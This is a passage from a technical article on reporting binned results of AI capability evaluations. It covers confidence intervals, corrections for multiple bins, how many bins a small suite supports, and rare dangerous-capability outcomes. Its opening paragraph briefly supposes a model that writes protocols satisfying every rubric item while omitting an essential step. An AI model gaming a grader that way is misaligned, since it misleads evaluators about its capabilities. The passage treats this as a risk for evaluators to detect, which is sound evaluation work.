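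Merging bins this way assumes that the true outcome rate never falls as the score rises. Dimitriadis and colleagues call this assumption natural, and note that practitioners routinely dismiss decreasing estimates as artefacts. Roelofs and colleagues give a reason to expect it to hold for models trained by maximum likelihood to predict the outcome, but they don't necessarily expect it to hold on data unlike the training data. Their reason doesn't apply to a rubric total, which isn't a trained prediction. If a model has learned to write protocols that satisfy every rubric item but omit an essential step, the highest scores could go with less usable work, and merging would hide this.

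Merging by outcome also uses the verdicts twice, once to choose the bins and once to compute the interval, so the ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval for the merged bin loses its coverage guarantee. Dimitriadis and colleagues use resampling or large-sample theory for their uncertainty bands instead of exact binomial intervals. An evaluator who wants to keep a guarantee could make the intervals wide enough to hold at once for every group of neighbouring bins that merging could produce. Three bins allow six such groups (three single bins, two pairs and the whole scale), and the intervals remain valid whichever of them the report prints.

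Merging a bin because it has too few runs is less of a problem, since a rule such as "join any bin with fewer than ten runs to the bin below it" doesn't depend on the verdicts. But the rule takes effect when chance has left a score range short of runs, so the merged bin slightly under-represents that range. Using an earlier model's scores on other tasks to decide which bins to merge avoids this.

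The evaluators have to write down either kind of rule before they see the verdicts. Otherwise they could merge bins when the high bin looks alarming and keep them separate when it looks reassuring, and readers couldn't tell. Unless the evaluators have a strong reason to believe that the rate never falls as the score rises, the safest rule is to leave a reversal in the table, where the wide intervals show how weak the evidence for it is.

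### Comparing one model with the next

Equal-count bins seriously complicate comparisons between a new model and an older one, which most capability reports make. Suppose the top third of the old model's scores begins at 0.70 and the top third of the new model's begins at 0.88. The row labelled "high" then covers a different range of scores in each report. The observed approval rate in that row may rise even if experts would approve work of any given score equally often from both models. Each bin still has a third of the runs, so the improvement in scores is visible only in the boundaries, which many readers will skip.

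With cut-offs fixed at 0.35 and 0.70, the new model might have 4 runs in the low bin, 15 in the middle and 41 in the high bin, where the old model had 20 in each. The increase from 20 high-scoring runs to 41 is itself a finding, and the high bin covers the same range of scores for both models. The drawback is that the new model's low bin has a wide interval, from 0% to 60% with 0 usable runs out of 4.

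For a series of reports, fixed cut-offs are worth that loss, because developers care more about whether "high" still means the same thing than about a precise estimate for low-scoring runs, which the new model rarely produces. If the scale has no natural dividing lines, developers can choose boundaries that split the first model's runs into equal-count bins, then keep those boundaries for every later model. On fresh tasks, these are ordinary fixed cut-offs. Fixed cut-offs keep their meaning only as long as the rubric and the graders stay the same. If a developer reweights the rubric, 0.70 no longer marks the same quality of work, and someone has to rescore the old runs before comparing the rows.

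## The confidence interval for each bin

If the evaluators fix the bin boundaries without using the verdicts and the runs are independent, the number of usable runs among the n runs in a bin follows a binomial distribution, so they can compute an interval for the bin probability p. A later section covers what happens when several runs share a task or a family of similar tasks, and so may not be independent.

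### Turning two tests into an interval

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, contains every value of p for which the observed count would not be too surprising. In the middle bin of the invented example, experts approved 7 of 20 runs.

If p were 10%, the chance of 7 or more usable runs would be about 0.2%, so 10% is hard to believe. The chance rises to 2.2% if p is 15% and 3.0% if p is 16%. A 95% interval may miss p 5% of the time, and Clopper and Pearson allot half of that to each end. A value of p is therefore too low if the chance of 7 or more usable runs is less than 2.5%. The chance reaches 2.5% when p is 15.4%, which is the lower limit.

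The upper limit is 59.2%, the value of p at which the chance of 7 or fewer usable runs is 2.5%. That chance would be 2.6% if p were 59% and 2.1% if p were 60%.

In general, let X be the number of usable runs and α the allowed failure rate, 0.05 for a 95% interval. The limits p_L and p_U solve

Σ C(n, k) p_L^k (1 − p_L)^(n − k) = α/2, summing over k from X to n

Σ C(n, k) p_U^k (1 − p_U)^(n − k) = α/2, summing over k from 0 to X

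where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The first sum is the chance of X or more usable runs if the bin probability is p_L, and the second is the chance of X or fewer if it is p_U.

Whatever the true p is, the interval contains it at least 95% of the time. The interval lies wholly above p only when the count is so high that p fails the first test, and wholly below p only when the count is so low that p fails the second. Each of these happens at most 2.5% of the time.

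Nobody has to find the limits by trial and error. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives them as

p_L = B(α/2; X, n − X + 1)

p_U = B(1 − α/2; X + 1, n − X)

where B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b, the value below which a fraction q of that distribution lies. The beta distribution comes in through order statistics, which also justified the equal-count bins. Imagine giving each run a random number between 0 and 1 and calling the run usable if its number is below p. At least X runs are usable exactly when the X-th smallest number is below p, and the X-th smallest of n such numbers has a beta distribution with parameters X and n − X + 1.

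For the middle bin the formulas give B(0.025; 7, 14) = 0.154 and B(0.975; 8, 13) = 0.592. In Excel the function is BETA.INV.

### Bins in which nothing happened

Suppose the experts had approved none of the 20 runs in the low bin. The observed frequency is 0%, and the lower limit is 0 as well. The upper limit has a simple formula, because the only way to get zero usable runs is for every run to fail, which has probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to α/2 gives

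p_U = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

For 20 runs and α = 0.05, this is 16.8%. A report that gives "0%" for this bin without the interval would hide the fact that one run in six could be usable. A single approved run moves the upper limit from 16.8% to 24.9%, so in a bin like this one mistaken verdict by the experts matters a good deal. (A bin with no runs at all is a different case. It has no observed frequency, and its interval is 0% to 100%.)

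The textbook interval, called the Wald interval, does not work here. It is the observed frequency plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. When none of the runs is usable, the standard error is zero, so the interval is the single point 0%. With 1 usable run out of 20, it extends from −4.6% to 14.6%. *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both failures on a real 20-question test of tool use, where some models' error bars vanish and others extend past 0% or 100%. The CLT (central limit theorem) justifies the Wald interval for large samples.

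Readers often care about only one end of the interval. A developer who wants to argue that low-scoring work is rarely usable needs only an upper limit. A *one-sided* limit puts the whole 5% chance of error at one end. For 0 usable runs out of 20, the one-sided upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. For 1 out of 20 it is 21.6%, compared with 24.9% for the two-sided interval. Someone arguing that high-scoring work is dangerous needs a lower limit. For 16 out of 20, the one-sided lower limit is 59.9%, compared with 56.3% for the two-sided interval.

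The evaluators have to choose between one-sided and two-sided intervals before they see the verdicts. If they use two-sided intervals but switch to the one-sided limit for bins with no usable runs, they lose the guaranteed coverage, even though an interval that starts at zero can't be too high. For example, suppose the bin probability is 14% and the bin has 20 runs. There is a 4.9% chance of no usable runs, in which case the upper limit of 13.9% is too low, and a 1.5% chance of 7 or more, in which case the whole two-sided interval is above 14%. The combined failure rate is 6.4%, which exceeds the 5% allowed for a 95% interval.

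Two-sided intervals are the better default for a general-purpose table, because one reader may want reassurance about the low bin while another looks for evidence of danger in the high bin.

### Why "exact" means at least 95%

The Clopper-Pearson interval is often called exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it with a normal curve. Its coverage is still rarely exactly 95%.

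With 20 runs there are only 21 possible counts, and therefore 21 possible intervals. The coverage at a given p is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain p. When p crosses the end of an interval, the total gains or loses that count's probability, so the coverage jumps. For 20 runs it is 95.9% when p is 50%, 96.8% when p is 35% and 99.3% when p is 12%. Because the exact intervals keep coverage at or above 95% even at its lowest points, coverage is higher elsewhere.

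Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) point out in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that no method can remove these jumps without adding random numbers to the data. So anyone choosing an interval has to decide whether 95% should be the minimum coverage or roughly the average.

The jumps also affect the Wald interval, with worse results because its coverage has no guaranteed minimum. Brown and colleagues found that when p is 50%, its coverage is 95.1% with 17 cases but only 91.9% with 40. When p is 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 cases but drops to 79.2% with 592.

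### Four intervals for the same counts

Three alternatives come up regularly, and all of them aim for coverage near 95% on average.

The Wilson interval, from 1927, also tests every possible p, but it uses a normal approximation with the standard error that p itself implies, √(p(1 − p)/n). The Wald interval uses the standard error estimated from the data, which is why it collapses when the count is zero. With z = 1.96, the Wilson limits are

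(X + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(X(n − X)/n + z²/4)

The first term moves the centre of the interval towards 50%, as if the evaluators had seen about two more usable runs and two more unusable ones.

The mid-P interval uses the same two binomial tests but counts only half the probability of the observed count. The middle bin's lower limit is the rate of usable runs at which the chance of 8 or more, plus half the chance of exactly 7, equals 2.5%.

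The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a standard prior distribution meant to carry little information about p, updates it on the data, and takes the central 95% of the result. Its limits are B(0.025; X + ½, n − X + ½) and B(0.975; X + ½, n − X + ½). These are the Clopper-Pearson formulas with the extra 1 split equally between the two parameters, so the Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson one.

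| Method (95%) | Low bin, 1 of 20 | Middle bin, 7 of 20 | High bin, 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.1–24.9% | 15.4–59.2% | 56.3–94.3% |
| Mid-P | 0.3–22.3% | 16.8–57.3% | 58.5–93.3% |
| Wilson | 0.9–23.6% | 18.1–56.7% | 58.4–91.9% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5–21.1% | 17.2–56.8% | 59.2–92.8% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval is about two to five percentage points wider than the others. This agrees with Thulin's result that its average width is approximately 2z√(p(1 − p)/n) + 1/n. The first term is the usual large-sample width, which the approximate intervals share. The 1/n term is roughly the extra width needed to guarantee coverage, and it is five points with 20 runs and one point with 100.

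The main claims from the original table don't depend on the interval method. In every row of this table, the middle bin's interval contains 50% and the high bin's interval is entirely above 50%. But the middle and high intervals overlap only under Clopper-Pearson, which is a good reason not to use overlap to test whether two bins differ.

### A guaranteed floor or a good average

Most statisticians who have compared these methods prefer the approximate ones. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is better than “exact” for interval estimation of binomial proportions*, argued that the coverage of exact intervals tends to be too high, while the Wilson interval's coverage is close to the stated level even in very small samples. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer, and every bin in the invented example is that small.

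Two recent studies reach similar conclusions for AI evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100). They then checked how often each method's interval contained the true rate, at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. In small samples, Wald intervals and bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, contained the true rate much less often than the stated level. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a flat prior came close to the stated level, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

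The Bayesian method had an advantage in this test. Its flat prior treats all success rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and the simulation drew the true rates the same way. A Bayesian interval has the right average coverage whenever the true rates are drawn from its prior. This advantage doesn't explain Wilson's good result. In an appendix, the researchers also tried other ways of drawing the true rates.

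In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested more methods for evalstats, a Python package that picks statistical methods for small AI evaluations. For yes-or-no results, he simulated 2,000 data sets for each combination of sample size and true pass rate, using 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%. He also drew small random samples from the results of large benchmarks, treating the pass rate on the full benchmark as the true rate.

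| Method | Average coverage, simulated | Lowest coverage, simulated | Average width, simulated | Average coverage, real data | Average width, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.209 | 95.8% | 0.246 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 0.202 | 95.6% | 0.244 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.230 | 97.5% | 0.272 |
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.182 | 90.6% | 0.240 |

Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for 10 to 100 cases. The Jeffreys interval did about as well, but Arawjo wanted to use only non-Bayesian methods for consistency. His package gives no statistics for fewer than 15 cases, so a bin of 20 runs would only just qualify.

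In the table, Clopper-Pearson intervals were on average about a tenth wider than Wilson's, but they were the only ones whose coverage never fell below 95%. Arawjo also combined width and accuracy in an *interval score*, which adds 40 times the size of any miss to the width of a 95% interval, so lower scores are better. On the simulated data, Wilson scored 0.244 and Clopper-Pearson 0.248, a difference of less than 2%. Fewer or smaller misses therefore offset most of the Clopper-Pearson interval's extra width.

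The simulation did not include pass rates below 2%, which matter for dangerous capabilities. With 20 runs and a bin probability of 0.88%, the Wilson interval covers the true value in only 83.8% of studies, because one or more usable runs put its lower limit at 0.89% or higher. Brown and colleagues describe modified Wilson and Jeffreys intervals that remove these sharp drops in coverage near 0% and 100%. The Jeffreys interval has a similar dip at a bin probability of 12%. Its upper limit with no usable runs out of 20 is 11.7%, and its coverage at 12% is 89.6%, compared with 99.3% for Clopper-Pearson. In both examples the nearest limit misses the true value by less than half a percentage point, so the errors would look smaller in a report than the coverage figures suggest.

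The choice between Wilson and exact intervals depends on what readers need the 95% for. Across hundreds of benchmarks, Wilson intervals will contain the true rate about 95% of the time, and they are narrower. But a capability report has only a few bins, each with a single unknown probability, and good average coverage over pass rates from 2% to 98% is weak evidence of good coverage for a bin whose true rate might be 1%. Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals because their coverage cannot fall below the stated level. He adds that the binomial distribution is unusual because it often describes the data accurately rather than just approximating it. For an evaluation, that holds only if the runs are independent.

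The wider Clopper-Pearson interval is arguably cautious only at its upper end. The higher upper limit helps if the worry is that people will underestimate a danger, but the lower limit is also lower than Wilson's, which weakens the evidence that a danger exists. In the high bin, the lower limit is 56.3% with Clopper-Pearson and 58.4% with Wilson.

Shorter intervals with guaranteed coverage exist, but they have awkward properties. According to Thulin, the 90% interval from the shortest method, Blyth-Still-Casella, isn't always contained in the 95% interval for the same data. Other versions sometimes consist of two separate pieces, and it would be hard to explain to a policymaker that the success rate is probably in one of two ranges but not in between.

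Clopper-Pearson is the best default for the binned format because the reason for grouping scores was to allow a coverage guarantee without assumptions about the unknown probabilities. A Wilson interval would be a few percentage points narrower, but its coverage is only good on average, so using it would lose part of that benefit. If the report also prints the counts, a reader who prefers Wilson can compute it in a minute.

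### All the rows at once

Each of the three intervals has at least 95% coverage on its own, but the chance that all three are right at once, the *simultaneous coverage*, can be lower. Each interval may fail 5% of the time, and if the failures never coincide they add up to 15%, so the guarantee for the whole table is only 85%. It rises slightly, to 0.95³ or 85.7%, if the bins are independent, as they are when the runs are independent and the cut-offs are fixed.

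The actual figure is usually better because Clopper-Pearson intervals usually contain the true probability more often than their stated confidence level. If the three bin probabilities were exactly 5%, 35% and 80%, all three intervals would contain the true values in about 93% of studies. But the evaluators don't know the bin probabilities, so they can't guarantee 93%.

The *Bonferroni correction* restores the joint confidence level to at least 95% by dividing the allowed 5% failure rate equally among the bins. With three bins, each interval may miss the true value 1.67% of the time, so each needs a confidence level of 98.3%. In the formulas, α/2 becomes 0.0083 instead of 0.025.

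| Bin | Usable | Separate 95% intervals | Intervals with 95% simultaneous coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 of 20 | 0.1–24.9% | 0.04–29.6% |
| Middle | 7 of 20 | 15.4–59.2% | 12.5–63.8% |
| High | 16 of 20 | 56.3–94.3% | 51.4–95.9% |

The correction makes the intervals about a fifth wider. The lower end of the high bin's interval is still slightly above 50%, so the claim that high-scoring work is usable more often than not still holds.

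The Bonferroni correction works whether or not failures in different bins are independent. The Šidák correction assumes they are independent and sets each bin's confidence level at 0.95^(1/3), or 98.30%, compared with 98.33% under Bonferroni. Arawjo recommends Šidák for small samples, but he tested it on differences between models, not on score bins. With three bins, the two corrections give nearly the same limits.

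The ordinary 95% interval for the high bin is enough if the evaluators said in advance that their conclusion would rest on that bin alone. But readers tend to pick out whichever row looks most alarming or reassuring, and the 95% guarantee doesn't apply to a row chosen after seeing the results. The corrected intervals keep that guarantee because they hold for all rows together. If a report has room for only one set of intervals and draws conclusions from the table as a whole, it should print the corrected ones. In either case, it should state which kind it uses.

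### Guarantees for every bin and guarantees on average

Gupta and Ramdas call the lenient version of calibration from the discussion of grouping *marginal* calibration and the strict version *conditional* calibration. Marginal calibration holds on average over new runs, while conditional calibration holds for all stated probabilities at once. Under a marginal guarantee, a report can be wrong every time about a bin that few runs reach.

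Ordinary Clopper-Pearson intervals fall between the two. Each bin's interval has at least 95% coverage, so the high bin's interval can't be wrong every time, but the chance that all the intervals are correct at once may be below 95%. The Bonferroni correction raises that chance to at least 95%.

Gupta and Ramdas get from the marginal to the conditional guarantee in the same way, by dividing the failure rate among the bins. If the smallest bin has m runs and there are B bins, their margins of error are

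√(ln(2/α)/(2m)) for the marginal guarantee

√(ln(2B/α)/(2m)) for the conditional guarantee

apart from a negligible term for random tie-breaking. With 20 runs in each of three bins and α = 0.05, these are 30 and 35 percentage points. Both come from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that is easy to work with but loose for small samples. The exact binomial calculation does better, with the 23 points given earlier for separate 95% intervals and 27 points after the correction for three bins.

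In Gupta and Ramdas's definition of conditional calibration, the only condition is the stated probability, which with three bins means the bin a run belongs to. Someone reading a report could easily mistake "conditional" for a claim about per-instance probabilities, which can differ widely within a bin even when conditional calibration is perfect.

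## How many bins a small suite supports

Every extra bin widens the intervals in a table because the same runs are split among more rows. If the intervals must all hold at once, each row also gets a smaller share of the allowed failure rate. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, warn that binning needs careful tuning to avoid inflated intervals, and the number of bins is the most obvious thing to tune.

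Evaluators could choose the number of bins by checking whether each interval is narrow enough to be worth reporting, whether there are enough runs to tell neighbouring bins apart, or how large an error the published distribution-free guarantee allows. With common thresholds, a suite of 60 tasks supports one bin by the width test, three by the separation test and none by the distribution-free guarantee. These counts assume that the tasks are independent and each is run once, because repeated runs of the same task add less information than new tasks do.

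### Intervals narrow enough to print

A Clopper-Pearson interval is widest when half the runs are usable. Evaluators don't know in advance how many runs will be usable, so they should plan for this case.

| Runs in the bin | Usable | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 18.7–81.3% | 63 |
| 20 | 10 | 27.2–72.8% | 46 |
| 30 | 15 | 31.3–68.7% | 37 |
| 50 | 25 | 35.5–64.5% | 29 |
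| 100 | 50 | 39.8–60.2% | 20 |

Halving an interval's width takes roughly four times as many runs. Fixed cut-offs make some intervals slightly wider, because chance fills the bins unevenly. If each of 60 runs is equally likely to land in any of three bins, the bin with the fewest runs will average about 16, and 8 usable runs out of 16 give an interval 51 percentage points wide.

How wide is too wide is a matter of convention, and the US National Center for Health Statistics has one for its own percentages. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, tell the agency's analysts to suppress any percentage based on fewer than 30 cases. If there are enough cases, the analysts compute a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval and apply these rules:

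- If the interval is 30 points wide or more, they suppress the percentage.
- If it is between 5 and 30 points wide, they also divide the width by the percentage itself and suppress the result if this relative width exceeds 130%.
- If it is 5 points wide or less, they can print the percentage.

A count of zero goes to a reviewer, because the absence of events can be informative. (Complex surveys have further rules.)

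By this standard, the three bins in the invented example are too small to report, because each has only 20 runs. A single bin of all 60 runs would be large enough. Experts approved 24 of those runs, or 40%, with an interval of 27.6–53.5%. A bin needs just under 50 runs to guarantee an interval narrower than 30 points, so 60 tasks support one bin.

The relative-width rule is stricter for rare outcomes. With 10 usable runs out of 100, the interval is 4.9–17.6% and the relative width is 127%, which just passes. With 5 out of 100, it is over 190%. For rare outcomes, the relative width depends almost entirely on the number of usable runs, so the rule in effect requires about ten or eleven, unless the bin is so large that its interval is under 5 points wide.

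Evaluators should use these thresholds to plan the number of bins, but not to delete rows afterwards. The agency needs an automatic rule partly because many of its reports have no room for intervals, whereas a binned capability report has an interval in every row. Deleting the high bin because it has only 20 runs would also hide that 16 of them were usable. Parker and colleagues let analysts print an unreliable percentage in a short, focused report if the analysts justify it and add a footnote. They suggest combining subgroups when planning a table, which for a capability report means using fewer bins. CDC's *Reliability of Estimates*, a tutorial for users of a national health survey, describes the standards as one set of guidelines that analysts may consider.

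### Enough runs to tell two bins apart

An interval can be too wide for a health agency and still show that high-scoring work succeeds more often than low-scoring work. *Power* is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size, and 80% is a common target. To compare bin probabilities p₁ and p₂ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the usual normal approximation requires this many runs in each bin:

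n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. For 20% against 50%, this gives 39 runs per bin. StatPages' *Proportion Difference Power / Sample Size Calculation*, an online calculator, also offers a continuity correction, which allows for the fact that counts are whole numbers. The correction raises the requirement here to about 45.

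The sample sizes in MRC CBU's table, *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, are usually within a run or two of those the uncorrected formula gives.

| Bin probabilities | Runs needed in each bin |
|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 21 |
| 20% and 50% | 40 |
| 20% and 40% | 83 |
| 20% and 30% | 295 |
| 40% and 50% | 389 |

With 20 runs per bin, the chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 50% is only about 50%, and with 30 runs it is about 69%.

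The invented suite did better than that because its frequencies are further apart. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the middle and high bins and about 0.04 for the low and middle bins. Readers can make both comparisons from the table, so a careful reader might halve the 5% threshold to 2.5% for each. Only the difference between the middle and high bins would then be significant.

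Both pairs of intervals overlap, though, and many readers would wrongly conclude that neither difference is significant. If two independent estimates each have a margin of error of 10 points, the margin for their difference is the square root of 10² + 10², or about 14 points. The intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are 20 points apart, so checking for overlap is a much stricter test than checking whether the difference exceeds its own margin.

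*Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a rule for reading the overlap between the 95% intervals of two independent means. If the intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.01. If they overlap by about half an arm, the p-value is about 0.05, where an arm is the distance from the estimate to one end of its interval. The rule fits the invented bins well even though they hold proportions rather than means. The low and middle intervals overlap by 9.5 points, with arms about 20 points long, and the middle and high intervals overlap by only 3 points.

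With narrower intervals, readers could test for a difference by checking whether two intervals overlap. In simulations of samples with different means, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that 84% intervals came closest to matching a 5% test. But a second set of intervals would confuse most readers of a capability report, and printing the p-value next to the table is simpler.

The cost of separation rises steeply with the number of bins, because the whole scale runs only from 0% to 100% and more bins means smaller steps. Suppose the bin probabilities rise in even steps from 10% in the lowest bin to 90% in the highest. The formula above then gives these requirements for 80% power on every neighbouring pair:

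| Bins | Step between neighbours | Runs per bin | Tasks in the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 points | 20 | 60 |
| 4 | 27 points | 54 | 216 |
| 5 | 20 points | 94 | 470 |
| 6 | 16 points | 153 | 918 |

Sixty tasks are just enough for three bins if the score separates good work from bad very well. With the continuity correction, three bins would need about 75 tasks.

Doubling the number of bins roughly halves the step, which quadruples the runs needed per bin and makes the suite about eight times larger. The number of distinguishable bins therefore grows only with the cube root of the suite's size. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) also recommends about N^(1/3) bins for N cases, but for a different reason: this number gives the best rate of convergence for a classifier built from bins. For 60 tasks the rule gives four bins of 15 runs, with intervals up to 52 points wide, and for 1,000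 tasks it gives ten bins. But a rate of convergence describes what happens as N grows, so it is weak guidance for 60 tasks.

### The same 60 runs in two bins

Suppose the evaluators had fixed a single cut-off in advance, and it happened to split the invented runs into two groups of 30.

| Grouping | Usable | Observed frequency | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
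| Three bins, low | 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.1–24.9% | 25 |
| Three bins, middle | 7 of 20 | 35% | 15.4–59.2% | 44 |
| Three bins, high | 16 of 20 | 80% | 56.3–94.3% | 38 |
| Two bins, lower | 4 of 30 | 13% | 3.8–30.7% | 27 |
| Two bins, upper | 20 of 30 | 67% | 47.2–82.7% | 36 |
| One bin | 24 of 60 | 40% | 27.6–53.5% | 26 |

The two-bin table is easier to read, and neither of its rows is as uninformative as the old middle bin. Its two intervals are 16 points apart, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.00005, which is strong evidence that higher-scoring work was usable more often.

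The intervals are hardly narrower, though. The upper bin has ten more runs than the old high bin, but its interval is only about 2 points narrower. Adding weaker runs moved its frequency from 80% towards 50%, where intervals are widest. The lower bin's interval became wider for the same reason.

After the regrouping, the report also can no longer support its strongest claim, that high-scoring work is usable more often than not, because the interval for the high-score bin now starts at 47.2%. It offers slightly less reassurance about low-scoring work too, because the upper limit for the low-score bin rises from 24.9% to 30.7%.

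Two bins would be better if the main claim is that the score predicts success, and three if the claim is about the best-scoring work. The evaluators have to choose the number of bins, like the boundaries, before they see the verdicts.

Both of the two-bin rows would still fail the health agency's standard. The upper bin's interval is more than 30 points wide, and the lower bin's relative width is about 200%. The same lower bin would pass if the report counted failures instead. Experts rejected 26 of the 30 runs, or 87%, and a width of 27 points is small relative to 87%. In such cases Parker and colleagues allow a report to show the larger percentage, with a footnote that its complement may be unreliable.

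### What the distribution-free guarantee allows

Gupta and Ramdas also write their margin of error for the conditional guarantee in terms of the suite's size, which links the number of bins directly to the guaranteed error. The formula starts from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the observed frequency among m independent runs differs from the bin probability by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). Setting that limit equal to each bin's share of the failure rate, α/B, and solving for ε gives

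ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

where n is the number of runs in the suite and ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. The formula subtracts 1 because equal-count binning leaves the boundary runs out of the count.

With 60 runs and α = 0.1, ε is 0.16 for one bin, 0.25 for two and 0.33 for three. Stating 50% for every run already guarantees an error of at most 0.5, so a limit of 0.33 is not much of an improvement.

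Most of the increase comes from having fewer runs in each bin. Going from one bin to three cuts m from 59 to 19, while the logarithm rises only from 3.0 to 4.1. *Combining Priors with Experience* (2024) uses a simpler version without the adjustment for several bins, B × ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), where δ is the failure rate. Under this formula, each extra bin needs as many runs as the first.

Gupta and Ramdas consider one bin reasonable for about 150 cases, with an error of about 0.1, and two bins for about 300. For larger samples they suggest 5 bins at 1,000 cases, 10 at 5,000 and 22 at 20,000. They call the discussion subjective. They fix α, plot the error ε against the number of bins B for the given sample, and choose by eye a point that balances a small error against *sharpness*, the degree to which the stated probabilities differ between cases, which is zero with one bin.

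Their suggestions for up to 1,000 cases all correspond to an error of at most 0.12. By that standard, 60 tasks are too few for even one bin.

This is too pessimistic for a report with exact intervals. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, so it doesn't use the fact that each outcome is a yes or no. It gives an upper limit on the binomial probabilities that Clopper and Pearson calculate exactly. The Hoeffding bound therefore keeps every value of p that the exact test keeps, and at the same confidence level the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding one. The table below uses half the width of the widest possible exact interval as the error, with 90% simultaneous coverage.

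| Bins for 60 runs | Error from the formula | Error from exact intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 in each of three bins, an evaluator would plan a little over 200 runs per bin using the formula, but about 120 using the exact calculation.

Exact intervals gain even more when the bin probability is near 0% or 100%, because they narrow there while Hoeffding's margin stays the same. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) used simulated scores to compare the two approaches and Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the spread of the data. At high thresholds, the Clopper-Pearson error with 100 samples was smaller than Bernstein's with 250.

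Park, Li and colleagues (2020) already replaced Hoeffding's bound with exact intervals in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, to attach guarantees to the confidence of image classifiers. They applied the Bonferroni correction described earlier to bins fixed in advance, and proved that the joint guarantee holds at any sample size. They also used the one-bin case, in which every prediction gets the same interval, to build guarantees for larger systems.

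### Rare outcomes

If the experts approve almost nothing, a single bin is the right choice, because splitting the suite mostly weakens the reassurance. Suppose none of the 60 runs is usable. In one bin, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 4.9%, so the evaluators can claim a success rate below 5% on tasks like these. In three bins of 20, the upper limit for each is 13.9%, which supports a much weaker claim.

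It is hard to show that a success rate is low. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 runs without a success, and a model with a true rate of 2% would succeed at least once in about 70% of such studies. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves for such negative claims. Applying them to published data, they find that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the thresholds their policy claims imply.

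Banks have the same problem with reliable borrowers, and one of their solutions keeps the bins. In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, Pluto and Tasche (2005) consider 100 borrowers in the safest grade, 400 in the middle and 300 in the riskiest, none of whom defaulted. They assume only that a riskier grade's default rate is at least as high as a safer grade's. Under that assumption, the safest grade's rate is highest when all three rates are equal, so its upper limit can be calculated from all 800 borrowers. At 95% confidence, the upper limits from safest to riskiest are 0.37%, 0.43% and 0.99%. Using only its own 100 borrowers, the safest grade would have a limit of about 3%.

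In a capability report, the lowest-scoring bin corresponds to the safest grade. If none of the 60 runs is usable and the success rate never falls as the score rises, the low bin can use the whole suite's 4.9% limit, but the high bin must keep its own 13.9% limit. Merging bins by outcome requires the same assumption about the success rate, and the assumption can fail in the same way here. Pooling also helps little if higher-scoring runs often succeed. In the invented suite, it would replace the low bin's 1 out of 20 with 24 out of 60.

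These limits depend heavily on the confidence level. For the safest grade, the limit is 0.09% at 50% confidence and 0.86% at 99.9%. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) reports that people within banks often disagree about which level to use, as do banks and their supervisors. A developer and its critics could easily disagree about it too, so the evaluators should set the level before the test.

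With a larger suite, unequal bins are often better. Suppose 12 of 300 runs are usable, with 0 in the lowest third of the score range, 1 in the middle third and 11 in the highest.

| Grouping | Usable | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal bins, low | 0 of 100 | 0–3.6% |
| Three equal bins, middle | 1 of 100 | 0.03–5.4% |
| Three equal bins, high | 11 of 100 | 5.6–18.8% |
| Two unequal bins, lower | 1 of 200 | 0.01–2.8% |
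| Two unequal bins, upper | 11 of 100 | 5.6–18.8% |

Joining the lower two bins loses almost no information, because their frequencies are nearly the same. It gives low-scoring work a tighter upper limit than either bin had alone and leaves the high bin unchanged. The health agency's rules would also require suppressing the middle row of the three-bin table and reviewing the low row, but would allow both rows of the two-bin table to be printed. The evaluators have to choose the unequal split beforehand. They could base it, for instance, on a score below which an earlier model rarely succeeded.

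### Suggested numbers by suite size

No published standard says how many score bins a capability suite should have. The numbers below are an original derivation, and they rest on these assumptions:

- The model attempts each task once, the tasks are independent draws from one population, and the bins hold equal numbers of runs.
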